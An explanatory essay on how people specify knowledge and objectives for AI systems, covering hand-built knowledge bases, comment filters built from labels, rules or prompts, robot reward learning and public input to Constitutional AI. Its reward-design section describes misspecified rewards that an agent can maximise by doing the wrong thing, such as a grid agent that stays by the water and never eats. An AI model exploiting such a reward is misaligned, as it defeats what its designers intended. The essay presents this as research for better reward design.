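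The hydrologist will also need an engineer. She would decide whether land behind an embankment counts as flood plain, and the engineer would decide whether "drains into" should be a separate relation from "flows into". AURA's developers used the division of labour suggested by the study of controlled English for years. The biology knowledge base that followed the evaluation took at least 12 person-years from biologists and five from knowledge engineers. If several people write, one of them should have the job of fitting the pieces together.

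The experienced chemist scored low because AURA could not store step-by-step procedures, which some of the questions needed, and because the chemist had tuned the knowledge base to the reference questions at the expense of the rest of the syllabus. Someone who works from competency questions can easily do the same, since the quickest way to fix a wrong answer may be to add a fact that answers only that question.

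The hydrologist can guard against this by having colleagues write, say, 100 questions and show her only 60. If the knowledge base later answers 80% of those correctly but only 40% of the hidden ones, she has been encoding answers to the questions she saw more than general knowledge of hydrology. Once she looks at a hidden question to find out why it failed, it becomes a practice question, and someone has to write a replacement.

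### From a textbook to language models

After the evaluation, Vulcan decided to encode a whole textbook, *Campbell Biology*. The biologists now went through the text sentence by sentence. *What Is Hard About Representing Biology Textbook Knowledge?* (Chaudhri, Goldenkranz and colleagues, 2011) describes two problems that came up with every sentence: deciding what would count as representing it, and choosing which basic classes and relations to use.

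*Communications of the ACM* reported during this work that four biologists in India had encoded 40% of the book, and that Vulcan planned to employ 18 and finish by the end of 2013. The published knowledge base, KB Bio 101, has over 5,500 classes and 100,000 axioms, but it covers only 24 chapters. The book has 56, according to the *Comparative analysis* paper. At the same rate, the whole book would have taken about 40 person-years, though later chapters might have gone faster by reusing work from earlier ones. That is far less than the thousand or more person-years spent on Cyc, but a lot for one introductory textbook.

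The biologists tested KB Bio 101 on more than 2,000 questions they had assembled, and it answered over 90% correctly. Since they used these questions during development, this score doesn't measure performance on new questions, unlike the team's earlier score of 75%.

Vulcan put the knowledge base into an electronic textbook called Inquire, which answered students' questions as they read. In a trial with three groups of 25 students, those with the printed book scored 71% on a homework test, those with Inquire but no question-answering scored 74%, and those with the full version scored 81%. The encoded knowledge probably helped, although the groups were small and took only one test. Richard Baraniuk, an engineer at Rice University who was building a rival textbook with machine learning, told Communications of the ACM that he agreed with the goal but doubted that anyone could afford to repeat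 the work for 50 more books.

Systems that learned from data soon answered exam questions better than systems whose knowledge was entered by hand. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, another of Paul Allen's organisations, started a project called Aristo in 2014. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019) reports that Aristo scored 91.6% on multiple-choice questions without diagrams from New York's exam for 13- and 14-year-olds, and over 83% on the equivalent for school leavers. The questions were easier than AURA's, and guessing would score about 25%, but nobody had to rewrite them for Aristo. Most of its success came from language models that had learned from text.

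By 2023, GPT-4 was far ahead of AURA. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it scored 5, the top mark, on AP Biology and 4 on both AP Chemistry and AP Physics 2, without any special training for the exams. AURA had come near a passing standard in biology and physics on less than a quarter of each syllabus. By April 2026, the best model in CodeSOTA's *reasoning benchmarks* had scored 91.9% on 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, compared with about 65% for specialists with doctorates answering in their own fields.

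There is little reason left to pay biologists to draw concept maps if the purpose is to answer science questions. Hand entry is easier to justify where people need a written rule to appeal to, such as a rule about flood plains, because a language model can score well in geography without providing one.

Even then, people may not need to write most of the rules themselves. In their 2025 proposal for a successor to Cyc, Chaudhri, who also worked on AURA, and colleagues argue that knowledge bases still depend on teams of engineers and subject experts, and that this has to change. They suggest that language models could interview the experts and translate what they know into formal statements, while people supply the intent and check the results. This would remove much of the drawing that took hundreds of hours in AURA. It might also remove some of the practice that helped the newly trained biologist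 understand her own knowledge base, and she would need that understanding to check a model's draft.

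## Teaching a classifier by labels, rules or prompts

The biologists who used AURA spent hundreds of hours encoding a few dozen textbook pages. The woman with the political video channel only wants a program to recognise harassing comments, but she may have just 15 minutes to teach it. She could label some comments for the program to learn from, write rules about the words in a comment, or describe harassment in plain English to a language model. Wang and colleagues had 37 participants try all three methods, each in a separate system.

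### How each kind of input becomes a decision

In the labelling system, participants marked comments "Remove" or "Keep". A ready-made model converted each comment x into a list of numbers, x₁, x₂ and so on, which are similar for comments with similar meanings. A learning method called naive Bayes then estimated which values were typical of removed comments and which of kept ones. For a new comment it calculated

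R = P(remove) × p(x₁ | remove) × p(x₂ | remove) × …

K = P(keep) × p(x₁ | keep) × p(x₂ | keep) × …

P(remove | x) = R / (R + K).

A result near 1 means the comment resembles the ones the participant removed. The system next selected comments with results near 0.5 for her to label, because those labels would be the most useful for training it.

The rule system did no learning. Each rule had one or two lists of phrases and an optional list of exceptions, and it removed a comment that contained

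(a phrase from list A) ∧ (a phrase from list B) ∧ ¬(a phrase from list C).

A rule could remove comments that contain both an insult and the name of a political party, unless they also mention gun rights. A language model suggested similar phrases for each list, and the program could catch spelling variants such as "coooool".

In the prompt system, participants described a kind of comment they did not want and could add a few examples. The program put this text inside fixed instructions and sent it to GPT-4 with ten comments at a time, and the model returned a 1 or a 0 for each comment. If a participant wrote several prompts, the program sent them separately so it could show which one had removed a comment. When the researchers sent all the prompts together in a pilot, the model skipped some comments and some prompts.

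### Fifteen minutes with each method

The participants, mostly undergraduates at two American universities, imagined that their own videos about gun control had gone viral. They worked with real comments from three videos by The Young Turks, a left-leaning news channel. The researchers had picked 800 comments so that about half were toxic according to Perspective API. After labelling their 100 test comments, participants spent 15 minutes with each system, not counting time spent waiting for the computer, in random order.

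| Difference after 15 minutes | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts minus rules | 0.001 | −0.023 | 0.232 | 0.105 |
| Prompts minus labels | −0.003 | 0.074 | 0.205 | 0.141 |
| Rules minus labels | −0.004 | 0.097 | −0.027 | 0.036 |

Prompts had significantly higher recall and F1 than labels or rules, and rules had significantly higher precision than labels. The other differences could be due to chance.

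The prompt filters also improved fastest. On average they reached 95% of their peak F1 within five minutes and 95% of their peak recall within seven. After that they gained little, while the other two kinds kept improving slowly. The prompts' lead over rules shrank from 0.155 at five minutes to 0.133 at ten and 0.105 at fifteen. At that rate, rules would have caught up after about another 20 minutes. This is a rough guess because each figure has a standard error of about 0.04, but it suggests the ranking might differ for someone who spends an evening on a filter.

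Precision was hard to improve with any method. It levelled off early for prompts and fell for rules before levelling off. With labelling, precision started so low that it rose quickly, but it still finished lowest. Participants usually responded to mistakes by adding another category of unwanted comment, because making an existing rule or prompt more specific took more thought. The rule and prompt systems removed any comment that matched at least one rule or prompt, so a new category could catch more unwanted comments but could never restore a harmless one that had been wrongly removed.

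### Why the accuracy scores were the same

Filters A and B in the earlier example had the same accuracy but different recall. The gap in recall can be much wider. Suppose again that 35 of 100 comments are unwanted. One filter removes 40 comments, 28 of which are unwanted. Another removes 18, 17 of which are unwanted.

| | Removes 40 | Removes 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted, removed | 28 | 17 |
| Unwanted, missed | 7 | 18 |
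| Harmless, removed | 12 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 81% | 81% |
| Precision | 70% | 94% |
| Recall | 80% | 49% |
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.64 |

Each filter makes 19 mistakes. F1 can be written in terms of the same counts:

F1 = 2 × right removals / (2 × right removals + mistakes).

That gives 56/75 for the first filter and 34/53 for the second. When two filters make the same number of mistakes, the one with more correct removals always has the higher F1, and it also removes more comments overall. F1 does not count the harmless comments that a filter leaves alone.

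So prompts did not necessarily produce better filters for everyone. One participant said he would rather lose an extra harmless post than see something he really didn't want, so the first filter would suit him. Another worried about ending up in an echo chamber and would prefer the second. The labelling system could also have removed more comments. It calculated a probability for each one, so its designers could have let participants remove everything above, say, 0.3. This would have raised recall, probably lowered precision, and might have narrowed the gap in F1.

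The averages also obscure differences between people. Prompts had higher average precision and recall than labels but the same average accuracy. This can happen because the averages cover 37 people, some of whom wanted to remove far more comments than others. If two filters were tested on the same comments and both had a precision above 50%, the one with higher precision and recall would also have higher accuracy.

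A bigger problem with the comparison is that each method used a different algorithm. GPT-4 had already learned a lot about insults before the experiment, while the naive Bayes classifier had to learn from roughly 130 comments. The experiment therefore shows which complete system worked best in 15 minutes, but not whether a description conveys a concept better than labels do, because nobody gave GPT-4 the labels.

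### Choosing a method

When participants ranked the three systems for use in real life, no system ranked significantly higher than the others. Their reasons depended on what they wanted to remove.

Labelling suited people who could recognise an unwanted comment but could not say what such comments had in common. They found it less demanding and less frustrating than the other methods. One participant trusted the algorithm to find the pattern more than she trusted herself, given her lack of time and experience. Labelling was the wrong method for people who already knew what they wanted, such as a participant who wanted to remove calls for violence but could find no such comments to label.

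Rules worked best for a named topic or event. One participant said she would use them if a bombing had affected her personally, because a short list of words would be enough to keep it out of her feed. A prompt about the bombing might also remove comments on similar subjects.

Prompts were easiest for people with general preferences that they could state clearly, such as "no hate speech". One participant said he could think of ten words out of a thousand and the model would understand the rest. Participants also looked at fewer comments while writing prompts, 53 on average, compared with 127 for rules and 133 for labels. This matters to people who want a filter because the comments upset them.

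| Method | How it tends to fail | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Too few examples of a rare kind, or a coincidence in the examples | Mistakes on some kinds of comment, with no label to blame |
| Rules | Rewording gets past the list, and harmless comments use the same words | The program highlights the phrase behind a wrong removal, but missed comments show up only among the kept ones |
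| Prompts | The model reads the description too broadly or lacks the context | Wrong removals that trace back to a whole prompt and to no particular word |

One participant worried about coincidences and wondered what would happen if all the comments he removed mentioned Texas. A classifier might learn to remove comments about Texas. He could check for this by giving it harmless comments about Texas.

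Some participants wrote rules that were too broad or too narrow. One rule removed any comment that mentioned a political party along with "kill", "dead" or "violence". Under a video about gun control, it would remove "Republicans should do something about gun violence". Another rule listed phrases such as "You bonehead Democrats", which are very unlikely to appear again. Rules also can't express how two things are related. One participant tried to remove personal attacks on organisations by listing attacks and organisations, but a comment can contain both without attacking the organisation.

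Participants' most common complaint about prompts was that GPT-4 ignored differences of degree. It treated calling someone a fool much like a serious attack, and one participant could not get it to distinguish threats from other uses of "shoot" and "kill". To regain control, several people wrote rule-like prompts that listed words such as "stupid" and "dumb". Others pasted in comments that the filter had misclassified, and four people used more than five examples.

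The channel owner can combine these methods. She could write a rule for the name of a guest who attracts abuse and a prompt for threats in general, and label comments when she can't explain what bothers her. She should keep her hundred test comments out of all three, so she can tell whether each addition helps.

### Does the model use the description?

A filter written as a prompt can match its author's judgments most of the time even if the model doesn't follow her description. If she describes harassment in the usual way, a model that ignores her description and applies the meaning of harassment it learned in training will still get most comments right. Following her description makes a noticeable difference only when her definition is unusual.

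Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, tested whether models follow the definitions in a prompt by shuffling definitions between labels, so that "rally" might carry the definition of another kind of protest. On news reports about protests, the small model Mistral-7B gave the answer that fitted the new definitions only 10.75% of the time and the original label 55.8% of the time. Further training on labelled reports raised the rate of original labels by about 11 percentage points and did not make the model follow the definitions more. A person might also be confused by a "rally" defined as a march, and larger models may do better, so the test probably exaggerates the problem for ordinary prompts.

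Newer models have a similar weakness with more natural instructions. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, had four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, apply three separate criteria to the same texts: offensive wording, harmful intent, and usable instructions for causing harm. The question "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" expresses harmful intent but contains no instructions, so it should fail the second criterion and pass the third, but Llama-3.1-70B marked it as failing both.

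Some real messages to a chatbot called for one verdict when judged by intent and another when judged by instructions. GPT-5.2 got both verdicts right for only 17% of these messages, and Gemini for 7%. The models also tended to flag mild or joking uses of offensive words and miss hostility in polite language. On a set of online comments, GPT-5.2 was 91% accurate in judging intent but caught only a third of the comments with harmful intent, which were too rare to lower its accuracy much.

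The reference verdicts in this test came from scores that another model, GPT-4.1, gave each text. On a sample of 200 texts, the majority verdict of five human annotators matched the reference in 82% to 98% of cases, depending on the criterion. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore be errors in the reference verdicts, but hardly enough to explain a score of 7%.

When a prompt filter's answer differs from its author's label, she has to work out whether the model, her definition or her label is wrong. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, suggest reading five to ten disputed texts of the same kind alongside the definition. If the definition clearly supports the label, the model is at fault, and rewording may not help. If it clearly supports the model's answer, the label is probably wrong. If it supports neither, she has to clarify the definition or make a decision she had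 avoided. Tai and Li tried this on two published sets of definitions and found that, on held-out texts, targeted rewording reduced the kinds of error they had diagnosed.

They also describe how much a written definition can leave out. One of the two sets concerned politicians claiming credit for the results of European summits. The original coders, who had trained together, reached an agreement of 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Independent coders who had only the published text reached about 0.43. Like the independent coders, a language model has no access to what the original coders settled in discussion.

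The channel owner can use another of Tai and Li's checks to find out whether the model is relying on the name of her category. She replaces "harassment" with a code such as "L001" and keeps the definition the same. If the verdicts change a lot, the model was relying heavily on the name.

Pasting labelled examples into the prompt can help, but the choice of examples matters. Mishra and colleagues gave Mistral-7B the labelled texts most similar to the one it had to classify, and its F1 on reports of political violence rose from 0.548 to 0.774. Random examples made the results worse in every comparison. On the two tasks where similar examples helped most, choosing the most common label among them, without any language model, achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement. So the model may mostly be copying the examples' labels, and someone who revises her definition but pastes in old labels that conflict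 with it could undo the revision.

### Highlighting the words that matter

A label marks a comment as unwanted but doesn't record why. Before language models could use written descriptions, researchers tried to let users show why by marking the relevant words. They called this method "feature labelling", where a feature is any property of a text that helps to classify it.

Wong, Oberst and colleagues (2011), in *End-User Feature Labeling*, recruited 43 people with no background in machine learning, most of them students. Each had 12 minutes with 24 correctly labelled messages from four online discussion groups, about computers, things for sale, medicine and outer space. Participants highlighted any text they thought would help a computer recognise the topic of future messages, and produced about 32 features each.

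The program classified a new message by comparing it with the 24 labelled ones, giving more weight to the more similar ones. The highlights changed how it measured similarity. If a participant had marked "space shuttle" as a sign of outer space, the program treated a new message containing the phrase as more similar to the six messages about space and less similar to the rest.

The highlights improved the classifier significantly on average, but less than ideal features would have done. To find ideal features, the researchers had a program measure how much each word reduces uncertainty about the topic:

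information gain of w = H(topic) − H(topic | w),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The program's choices averaged 0.078 and the participants' 0.035. However, the program had used the labels of the whole collection, which no user would have.

The program's best word for medicine was "writes", which none of the 43 participants chose. It probably comes from the line that introduces a quotation in a reply, so it could help on these messages but be useless on a medical website. Participants chose words more closely related to the topic, such as "cold" together with "flu". These might work better in a new setting, but the experiment tested them only on messages from the same groups. About 40% of the participants' features, mostly phrases and combinations of words, were not in the program's starting list of single words.

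Later tools turned highlights into rules or prompts. In *Ruler* (Evensen, Ge and Demiralp, 2020), a user highlights "book" and "great" in a review, and the tool suggests rules, for example that any product word near any word of praise indicates a positive review. Users found this easier than programming the rules and got similar results, but all ten were data scientists who could program.

The tool in *Cross-Dataset Bloom Question Classification* (2026) sorts exam questions by the level of thinking they require. Teachers supply a few example questions for each level, and the tool extracts their main verbs and puts the examples and verbs into a prompt. Fifty people who tried it for ten minutes gave it a usability score of 78.2 out of 100. The test did not check whether the users' examples produced correct classifications.

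### Letting the model ask questions

People forget to mention things in a description. In *BYOC* ("Build Your Own Classifier"), Bohra, Verkes and colleagues (2023) had a language model ask about what was missing. A user says what the classifier is for and briefly describes each category. The model then asks her questions about some examples, one at a time. After an email from a doctor, it might ask whether health emails are important to her, and she might reply that all her appointments are. The model predicts a category and gives its reason. She corrects either if necessary, and the model rewrites the descriptions. Only these descriptions go into the final prompt.

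Thirty people used BYOC to sort their own email into important and unimportant. Each person trained it on ten emails, answering three questions about each one, and labelled ten more to test it.

| What the classifier had to work with | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own descriptions | 66.7% |
| The same, with long emails summarised | 71.0% |
| Also the labelled emails | 74.7% |
| Also the user's explanations | 74.7% |
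| Also the questions and answers | 76.7% |
| Descriptions written with BYOC | 90.0% |
| One small model trained on everyone's emails | 78.3% |

Only 36% of the emails were important, so a classifier that called every email unimportant would have been right about 64% of the time. The users' own descriptions were barely more accurate. But the test put the descriptions at a disadvantage, because users wrote them before answering any questions and labelled the test emails afterwards. Several said the questions had reminded them of cases they had forgotten. If their idea of an important email changed as they answered, their first description was partly wrong by the time of the test.

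The gap between 76.7% and 90% is more informative, since both classifiers drew on the same answers. It suggests that the 2023 version of GPT-4 worked better from a clear description of the answers than from the full record. Users could also edit the final descriptions, which may account for some of the gain. The shared model was much smaller than GPT-4 as well as impersonal, which weakens the comparison with it as evidence for personal classifiers.

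Ten test emails per person are too few to measure how well BYOC worked for any one person. The researchers worked for Bardeen, which sells the tool, or had done the work there, and no independent test is reported here. Still, the difference is too large to come from a lucky choice of 300 emails.

A stronger model does not always write a better description. When Bohra and colleagues used BYOC to sort research abstracts into 11 topics, accuracy was 74.8% with descriptions written by GPT-3.5 and 63.2% with descriptions written by GPT-4. The GPT-4 descriptions were longer and too closely tied to the training examples, so a user who sees details of a single email in her description should probably delete them.

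In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), experts answer questions only about difficult examples, those on which several models disagree. A model then uses the answers to rewrite the category definitions. It is instructed to leave out any example that the experts' answers do not settle, which should stop it from inventing a rule on their behalf.

### Steering the changes to a prompt

BYOC helps most at the start, but the prompt filters in the experiment comparing three methods stopped improving after five minutes. *Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025), a later tool by three of the researchers from that experiment, is designed for the stage after that. It divides a prompt into a general description, a list of what to catch and a list of what to leave alone, with four examples. It classifies every comment five times and uses the majority verdict. When the five verdicts differ,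 it has the user label the comment, because the description may not make clear how to classify it.

Once the filter has made some mistakes, the user can pick one and explain what is wrong with it, or look at groups of similar mistakes that the program has found. A language model then proposes changes, each adding or editing one item in the two lists. The user can therefore narrow a filter without rewriting it, which participants in the earlier experiment found hard. In a later version for YouTube, the user also sees how many known mistakes each change would fix and how many new ones it would introduce.

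Sixteen students tested Promptimizer on political hate speech or on comments about food culture. They labelled 20 comments to create a filter, then refined it three times. Average F1 rose from 0.710 to 0.756. A program that revised the same starting prompt without their help reached 0.749, so their work made no measurable difference to performance. Yet all 16 preferred to refine the filter themselves, although they found it mentally demanding. They found the changes easier to understand and thought their filters performed better.

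The published averages don't quite fit together. Average recall before refinement was 0.507. Even if a filter with that recall never removed a harmless comment, its F1 could be at most

2 × 0.507 / (1 + 0.507) ≈ 0.67,

and averaging over several people cannot raise this limit. An average F1 of 0.710 is therefore impossible if both figures cover the same people and use the usual definitions. The two methods may still have performed about equally well, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

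Participants may have valued something that F1 does not measure. One wanted his hate-speech filter to prioritise racism and xenophobia over comments that were merely mean, but F1 counts every mistake equally. Another realised that some of her first labels were wrong and changed them, while the automatic program continued to fit the old ones. But people also tend to think well of things they have worked on, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that effort may have biased the ratings.

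In a three-week trial, ten YouTube creators made 41 filters with the version built for them. Of these, 23 caught unwanted comments and 18 found welcome ones, such as ideas for new videos. The trial required each person to create at least one filter a week, which accounts for 30 of the 41. Six of the ten were interested in using the tool afterwards, and most of the other four had too few comments to need it. The researchers did not measure the filters' accuracy.

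The filters received only the text of each comment, so they could not tell whether it was relevant to the video. One creator wanted to catch personal attacks on herself, but her filter also caught insults between two viewers. A better description could not have fixed this unless the program also gave the model the rest of the thread. Running the filters on a 2023 version of GPT-4 cost $20 to $30 per person per week, and to keep the cost down, the researchers limited how many old comments and possible changes the tool considered. For a channel with a few dozen comments a day, reading them all may be easier than using filters.

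## Stating the objectives a system should pursue

Even if a filter recognised every harassing comment, the owner of the video channel would still have to decide whether to hide the comments, warn the senders or do nothing. A category such as "harassing comment" defines what belongs in it, while an objective states what a system should bring about and how much of something else it may give up to do so.

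The difference matters when the filter is unsure. Suppose the owner thinks that missing a harassing comment is as bad as hiding three harmless ones. If a comment has probability p of being harassing, leaving it up does 3p units of harm on average and hiding it does 1 − p. The filter should therefore hide it when 3p > 1 − p, or p > 0.25. Someone who minds both mistakes equally would use a threshold of 0.5, even if she agreed with the owner about which comments are harassing.

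### Rewards as weighted sums

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and learns to choose those that bring the highest total reward. Its designers state the objective by deciding what earns a reward. In robotics they often use a weighted sum:

R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Each feature f is a measurable aspect of the robot's behaviour, such as the length of its path, and choosing features is much like choosing concepts. Each weight w sets how much a feature counts, and is negative if the feature is undesirable. Together, the weights set the rate at which the robot trades one feature for another.

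Suppose a robot arm is carrying coffee across a desk. It can take a path of length 10 over a laptop or a path of length 12 around it. If length is the only feature in the reward, with a weight of −w, the rewards are −10w and −12w. The path over the laptop has the higher reward for every positive w, so weakening the preference for short paths can't make the robot take the detour.

Now add a feature that is 1 if the path crosses the laptop and 0 if it doesn't, with a penalty of p, and set the weight on length to −1:

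over the laptop: −10 − p

around the laptop: −12

The detour wins once p is greater than 2.

Without the laptop feature, a person's corrections can make things worse. Imagine that the laptop's owner pushes the arm onto the detour. A common kind of learning rule changes each weight in proportion to how much the push changed that feature:

new weight = old weight + α × (feature on her path − feature on the robot's path)

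With α = 0.1 and a starting weight of −1, the weight on length becomes −1 + 0.1 × (12 − 10) = −0.8. The robot still prefers the path that crosses the laptop, so she pushes again. After five pushes the weight is zero and the robot is indifferent between the paths. A sixth push makes the weight positive, and the robot then prefers long paths whether or not they cross a laptop. Her corrections were all right, but they could change only the weight on length.

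Designers can avoid listing features by having a neural network learn the reward directly from demonstrations. But a few demonstrations fit many rewards. Someone who steers a cup around a laptop and keeps it upright might want to avoid the laptop, might want to keep the cup upright, or might simply like curved paths. The network needs many varied examples to tell these explanations apart.

### Teaching a missing feature

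In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) tried to let people supply the missing feature. Their robot compares a person's push with the smallest push that would have changed the known features in the same way. If the person's push was much larger, they were probably reacting to something the features don't cover, and the robot asks them to teach it a new one.

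She does this with "feature traces". For the laptop, she places the arm directly above it, where the feature is strongest, and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance. The program assumes that the feature never increases along the way, so each position ranks above all the later ones. A trace of 31 positions, the average length in the experiments on the real arm, yields 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 comparisons. A small neural network then learns a value f(s) for each position s that fits these rankings, using

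P(s ranks above s′) = e^f(s) / (e^f(s) + e^f(s′)).

People find such rankings easier to give than exact numbers. The method also assumes that the teacher knows what she was trying to correct. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), the first version of this work, calls that a fair assumption because the robot asks for traces only after she has corrected it.

Bobu and colleagues tested the method on 12 people, who had to drag a simulated arm with a mouse because of the pandemic. After practising on one feature, they gave ten traces for each of three others: height above the table, distance from the laptop and distance from a person. The features they taught were far closer to the intended ones than untrained features were, and not significantly worse than features the researchers taught in the same simulator (p = 0.096). However, a study this small could easily miss a difference.

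When the robot lacked only one feature, adding a participant's version gave a more accurate reward than a neural network that learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm. When participants had taught all the features, the reward was not reliably more accurate than the network's. *Aligning Robot and Human Representations* (2023) similarly concluded from the same data that good features help, but noise in them reduces the benefit. Several participants blamed the mouse, and moving a real arm might have produced cleaner traces.

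The study provides little evidence about lay people. All 12 participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which features to teach. Experts also gave the corrections and demonstrations that set the weights. The participants could teach a feature, but the researchers didn't test whether they would have noticed it was missing or known how much weight to give it. Some features are also hard to demonstrate. For example, a person who wants the robot to move "comfortably" may not know where to start a trace.

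Later methods replaced the dragging with questions. In *SIRL* (2023), novices each answered 100 questions about which of the robot's movements were similar. The program pooled their answers into shared features, which the researchers also tested on people who had not helped teach them. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) lets a feature's importance depend on the situation. For example, distance from a stove might matter more when the stove is hot. Twelve people aged 22 to 65 answered up to 100 questions about each of two features, in sessions of 70 to 90 minutes. At that pace, teaching a household robot ten features could take most of a working day.

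### Finding the right weight

A robot can have the right feature and still give it the wrong weight. Someone demonstrating how to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pass a laptop at a different distance each time. The robot can't infer from this whether she doesn't care about the laptop or wasn't paying attention to it.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, express this problem by giving each feature an attention level β:

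P(path) ∝ exp(β₁w₁f₁ + β₂w₂f₂ + …)

If β is zero for the laptop, the laptop's term is zero whatever its weight, so the demonstrations don't show how much the laptop matters. The program looks for features that vary unusually widely across the demonstrations. The robot then says it is uncertain how to handle that feature, such as distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations.

Twelve people with moderate experience of robots gave demonstrations to a real robot arm under three conditions. The robot named the feature in one, first showed them the path it currently rated best in another, and only asked for demonstrations in the third. The researchers measured how much the new demonstrations improved the robot's choice of paths, as a share of the range of rewards across all the test paths. The choices improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature and got slightly worse in the other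 two conditions, by 0.016 and 0.018.

Part of this gain came from the learning program rather than better demonstrations. When the robot had named a feature, the program gave the new demonstrations more influence over that feature's weight and less over the others. Without this adjustment, the new demonstrations made the reward worse even in the naming condition. When the researchers applied the adjustment to all three conditions, the differences among them were no longer significant.

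People who had watched the robot's path often misidentified what was wrong with it, even though the researchers had told them all four objectives beforehand. Yet five of the 12 liked this method best, as many as preferred hearing the feature named. One of them found it easier to make a small change to an existing path. Asking users which method they liked would therefore give a designer no reason to avoid the one that misled them.

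Choices between paths can also reveal a weight. In the coffee example, a person who prefers the detour of length 12 shows that her penalty p for crossing the laptop is above 2. If she would rather cross the laptop than take a detour of length 15, then −10 − p > −15, so p is below 5. A few more questions would narrow the range.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, had 12 people choose between pairs of simulated paths, with ten questions for each of two tasks. Some sets of questions focused on the feature that earlier demonstrations had left unclear, and some came with an explanation that named it. Focusing the questions and adding explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and together they helped more than their separate effects would predict. The explanations also reduced the participants' reported workload. However, the researchers told the program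 which feature was unclear, whereas a robot in a home would have to work that out and would sometimes be wrong.

Naming the feature has another drawback. If people think only about the laptop, their answers show which path is safer for the laptop but not how long a detour is worth taking. In simulations with one unclear feature, the reward improved over the first few questions and then got worse. One participant was unsure how much to favour the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features herself. It might be sensible to name the feature at first and later ask people to judge whole paths, though Merker and colleagues have not yet tested when to switch.

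### Errors in hand-written rewards

Professional designers usually write the reward themselves and adjust it until the system behaves well. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) asked researchers how they had designed the rewards in their publications on self-driving cars. They answered for eight publications, all of which had used trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

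Booth and colleagues then watched 30 experts write rewards for a small game. A program moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, thirst returns at random, and its task is to avoid hunger for as many of the 200 steps as possible. Each expert chose a learning algorithm and its settings, and wrote a reward by giving a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

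Although they had only four numbers to choose, 53% of the experts wrote a reward that did not encode the task. The best strategy under such a reward differed substantially from what the expert wanted. Booth and colleagues found that some of these failures arose because the experts misunderstood what the numbers meant. They tended to rate how good each situation was, but a learning algorithm maximises the total reward over time.

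An invented example shows how reasonable ratings can go wrong. Suppose thirst returns 14 steps after each drink, reaching the food takes six steps, and getting back and drinking takes another six. The table compares two strategies over 60 steps.

| Situation | Rating | Steps if it fetches food | Steps if it stays by the water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither hungry nor thirsty | 1 | 24 | 0 |
| Hungry only | 0.5 | 18 | 56 |
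| Hungry and thirsty | −1 | 18 | 4 |
| Total reward | | 15 | 24 |

The ratings rank the situations sensibly, but the program gets a higher total by standing next to the water and never eating. Setting "hungry only" to −0.5 would fix this, because the totals would then be −3 for fetching food and −32 for staying put.

Most of the experts (68%) also overfitted their rewards to the algorithm or settings they had chosen. A different reward would have worked better across a wider range of algorithms and settings. In separate experiments, Booth and colleagues compared thousands of rewards for the same game and found that a reward's rank under one set of conditions was a poor predictor of its rank under another. A designer who adjusts a reward by watching one program learn may therefore be fitting it to that program, and the reward could work less well after an upgrade.

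*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) had already suggested that a robot should treat a written reward only as evidence of what its designer wants. The designer has checked the reward only against the situations she had in mind. In a new situation, such as unfamiliar terrain, the robot should therefore consider other objectives she might have meant and avoid risks. Booth and colleagues' results support this approach, since the experts' rewards often described the task poorly.

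### Rewards written by people without training

*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) found that, at least for simple tasks, lay people handle rewards better than these mistakes by trained people in a tiny game might suggest. The study compared rewards with goals, which list the facts that should be true at the end, such as "the coffee is on the far side of the desk". People without AI expertise specified and interpreted rewards about as well as goals, although they strongly preferred goals.

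This does not mean that lay people write rewards better than Booth and colleagues' experts. Participants could do equally well with goals and rewards and still make many mistakes in both. Rani and colleagues also used tasks in which each action had only one possible outcome, and their participants did not have to choose a learning algorithm, so they could not overfit a reward to one.

The coffee example shows a limitation of goals. A planning program usually looks for the shortest way to reach a goal, so if the only goal is to have the coffee on the far side, it will go over the laptop rather than around it. Rani and colleagues prove that a reward can make some behaviour optimal even when no goal does. Their proof uses a reward of zero for everything, which makes all behaviour equally good, so it shows only that a reward can make the detour as good as the direct route. A penalty above 2 for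 going over the laptop makes the detour better.

It seems wiser to ask untrained people what matters and which of two outcomes they prefer than to ask them for numbers. A program can work out the weights from their choices, and an engineer can check how it adds them up. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a measure of how well a written reward agrees with a person's preferences between behaviours. It warns that the measure can mislead designers if the stated preferences are not what the person really believes.

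### Turning public statements into training principles

Nobody could list every feature that matters in a chatbot's answers, so developers also state objectives in ordinary sentences. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model compares responses against a list of principles called a constitution, and these comparisons help train the chatbot. People with no technical training can therefore write part of the objective.

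In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked members of the American public how an AI system should behave. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. The researchers recruited 1,002 adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements about the system's behaviour, and could add their own after casting 30 votes. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, because people in a pilot without examples had often proposed things outside the scope of the exercise.

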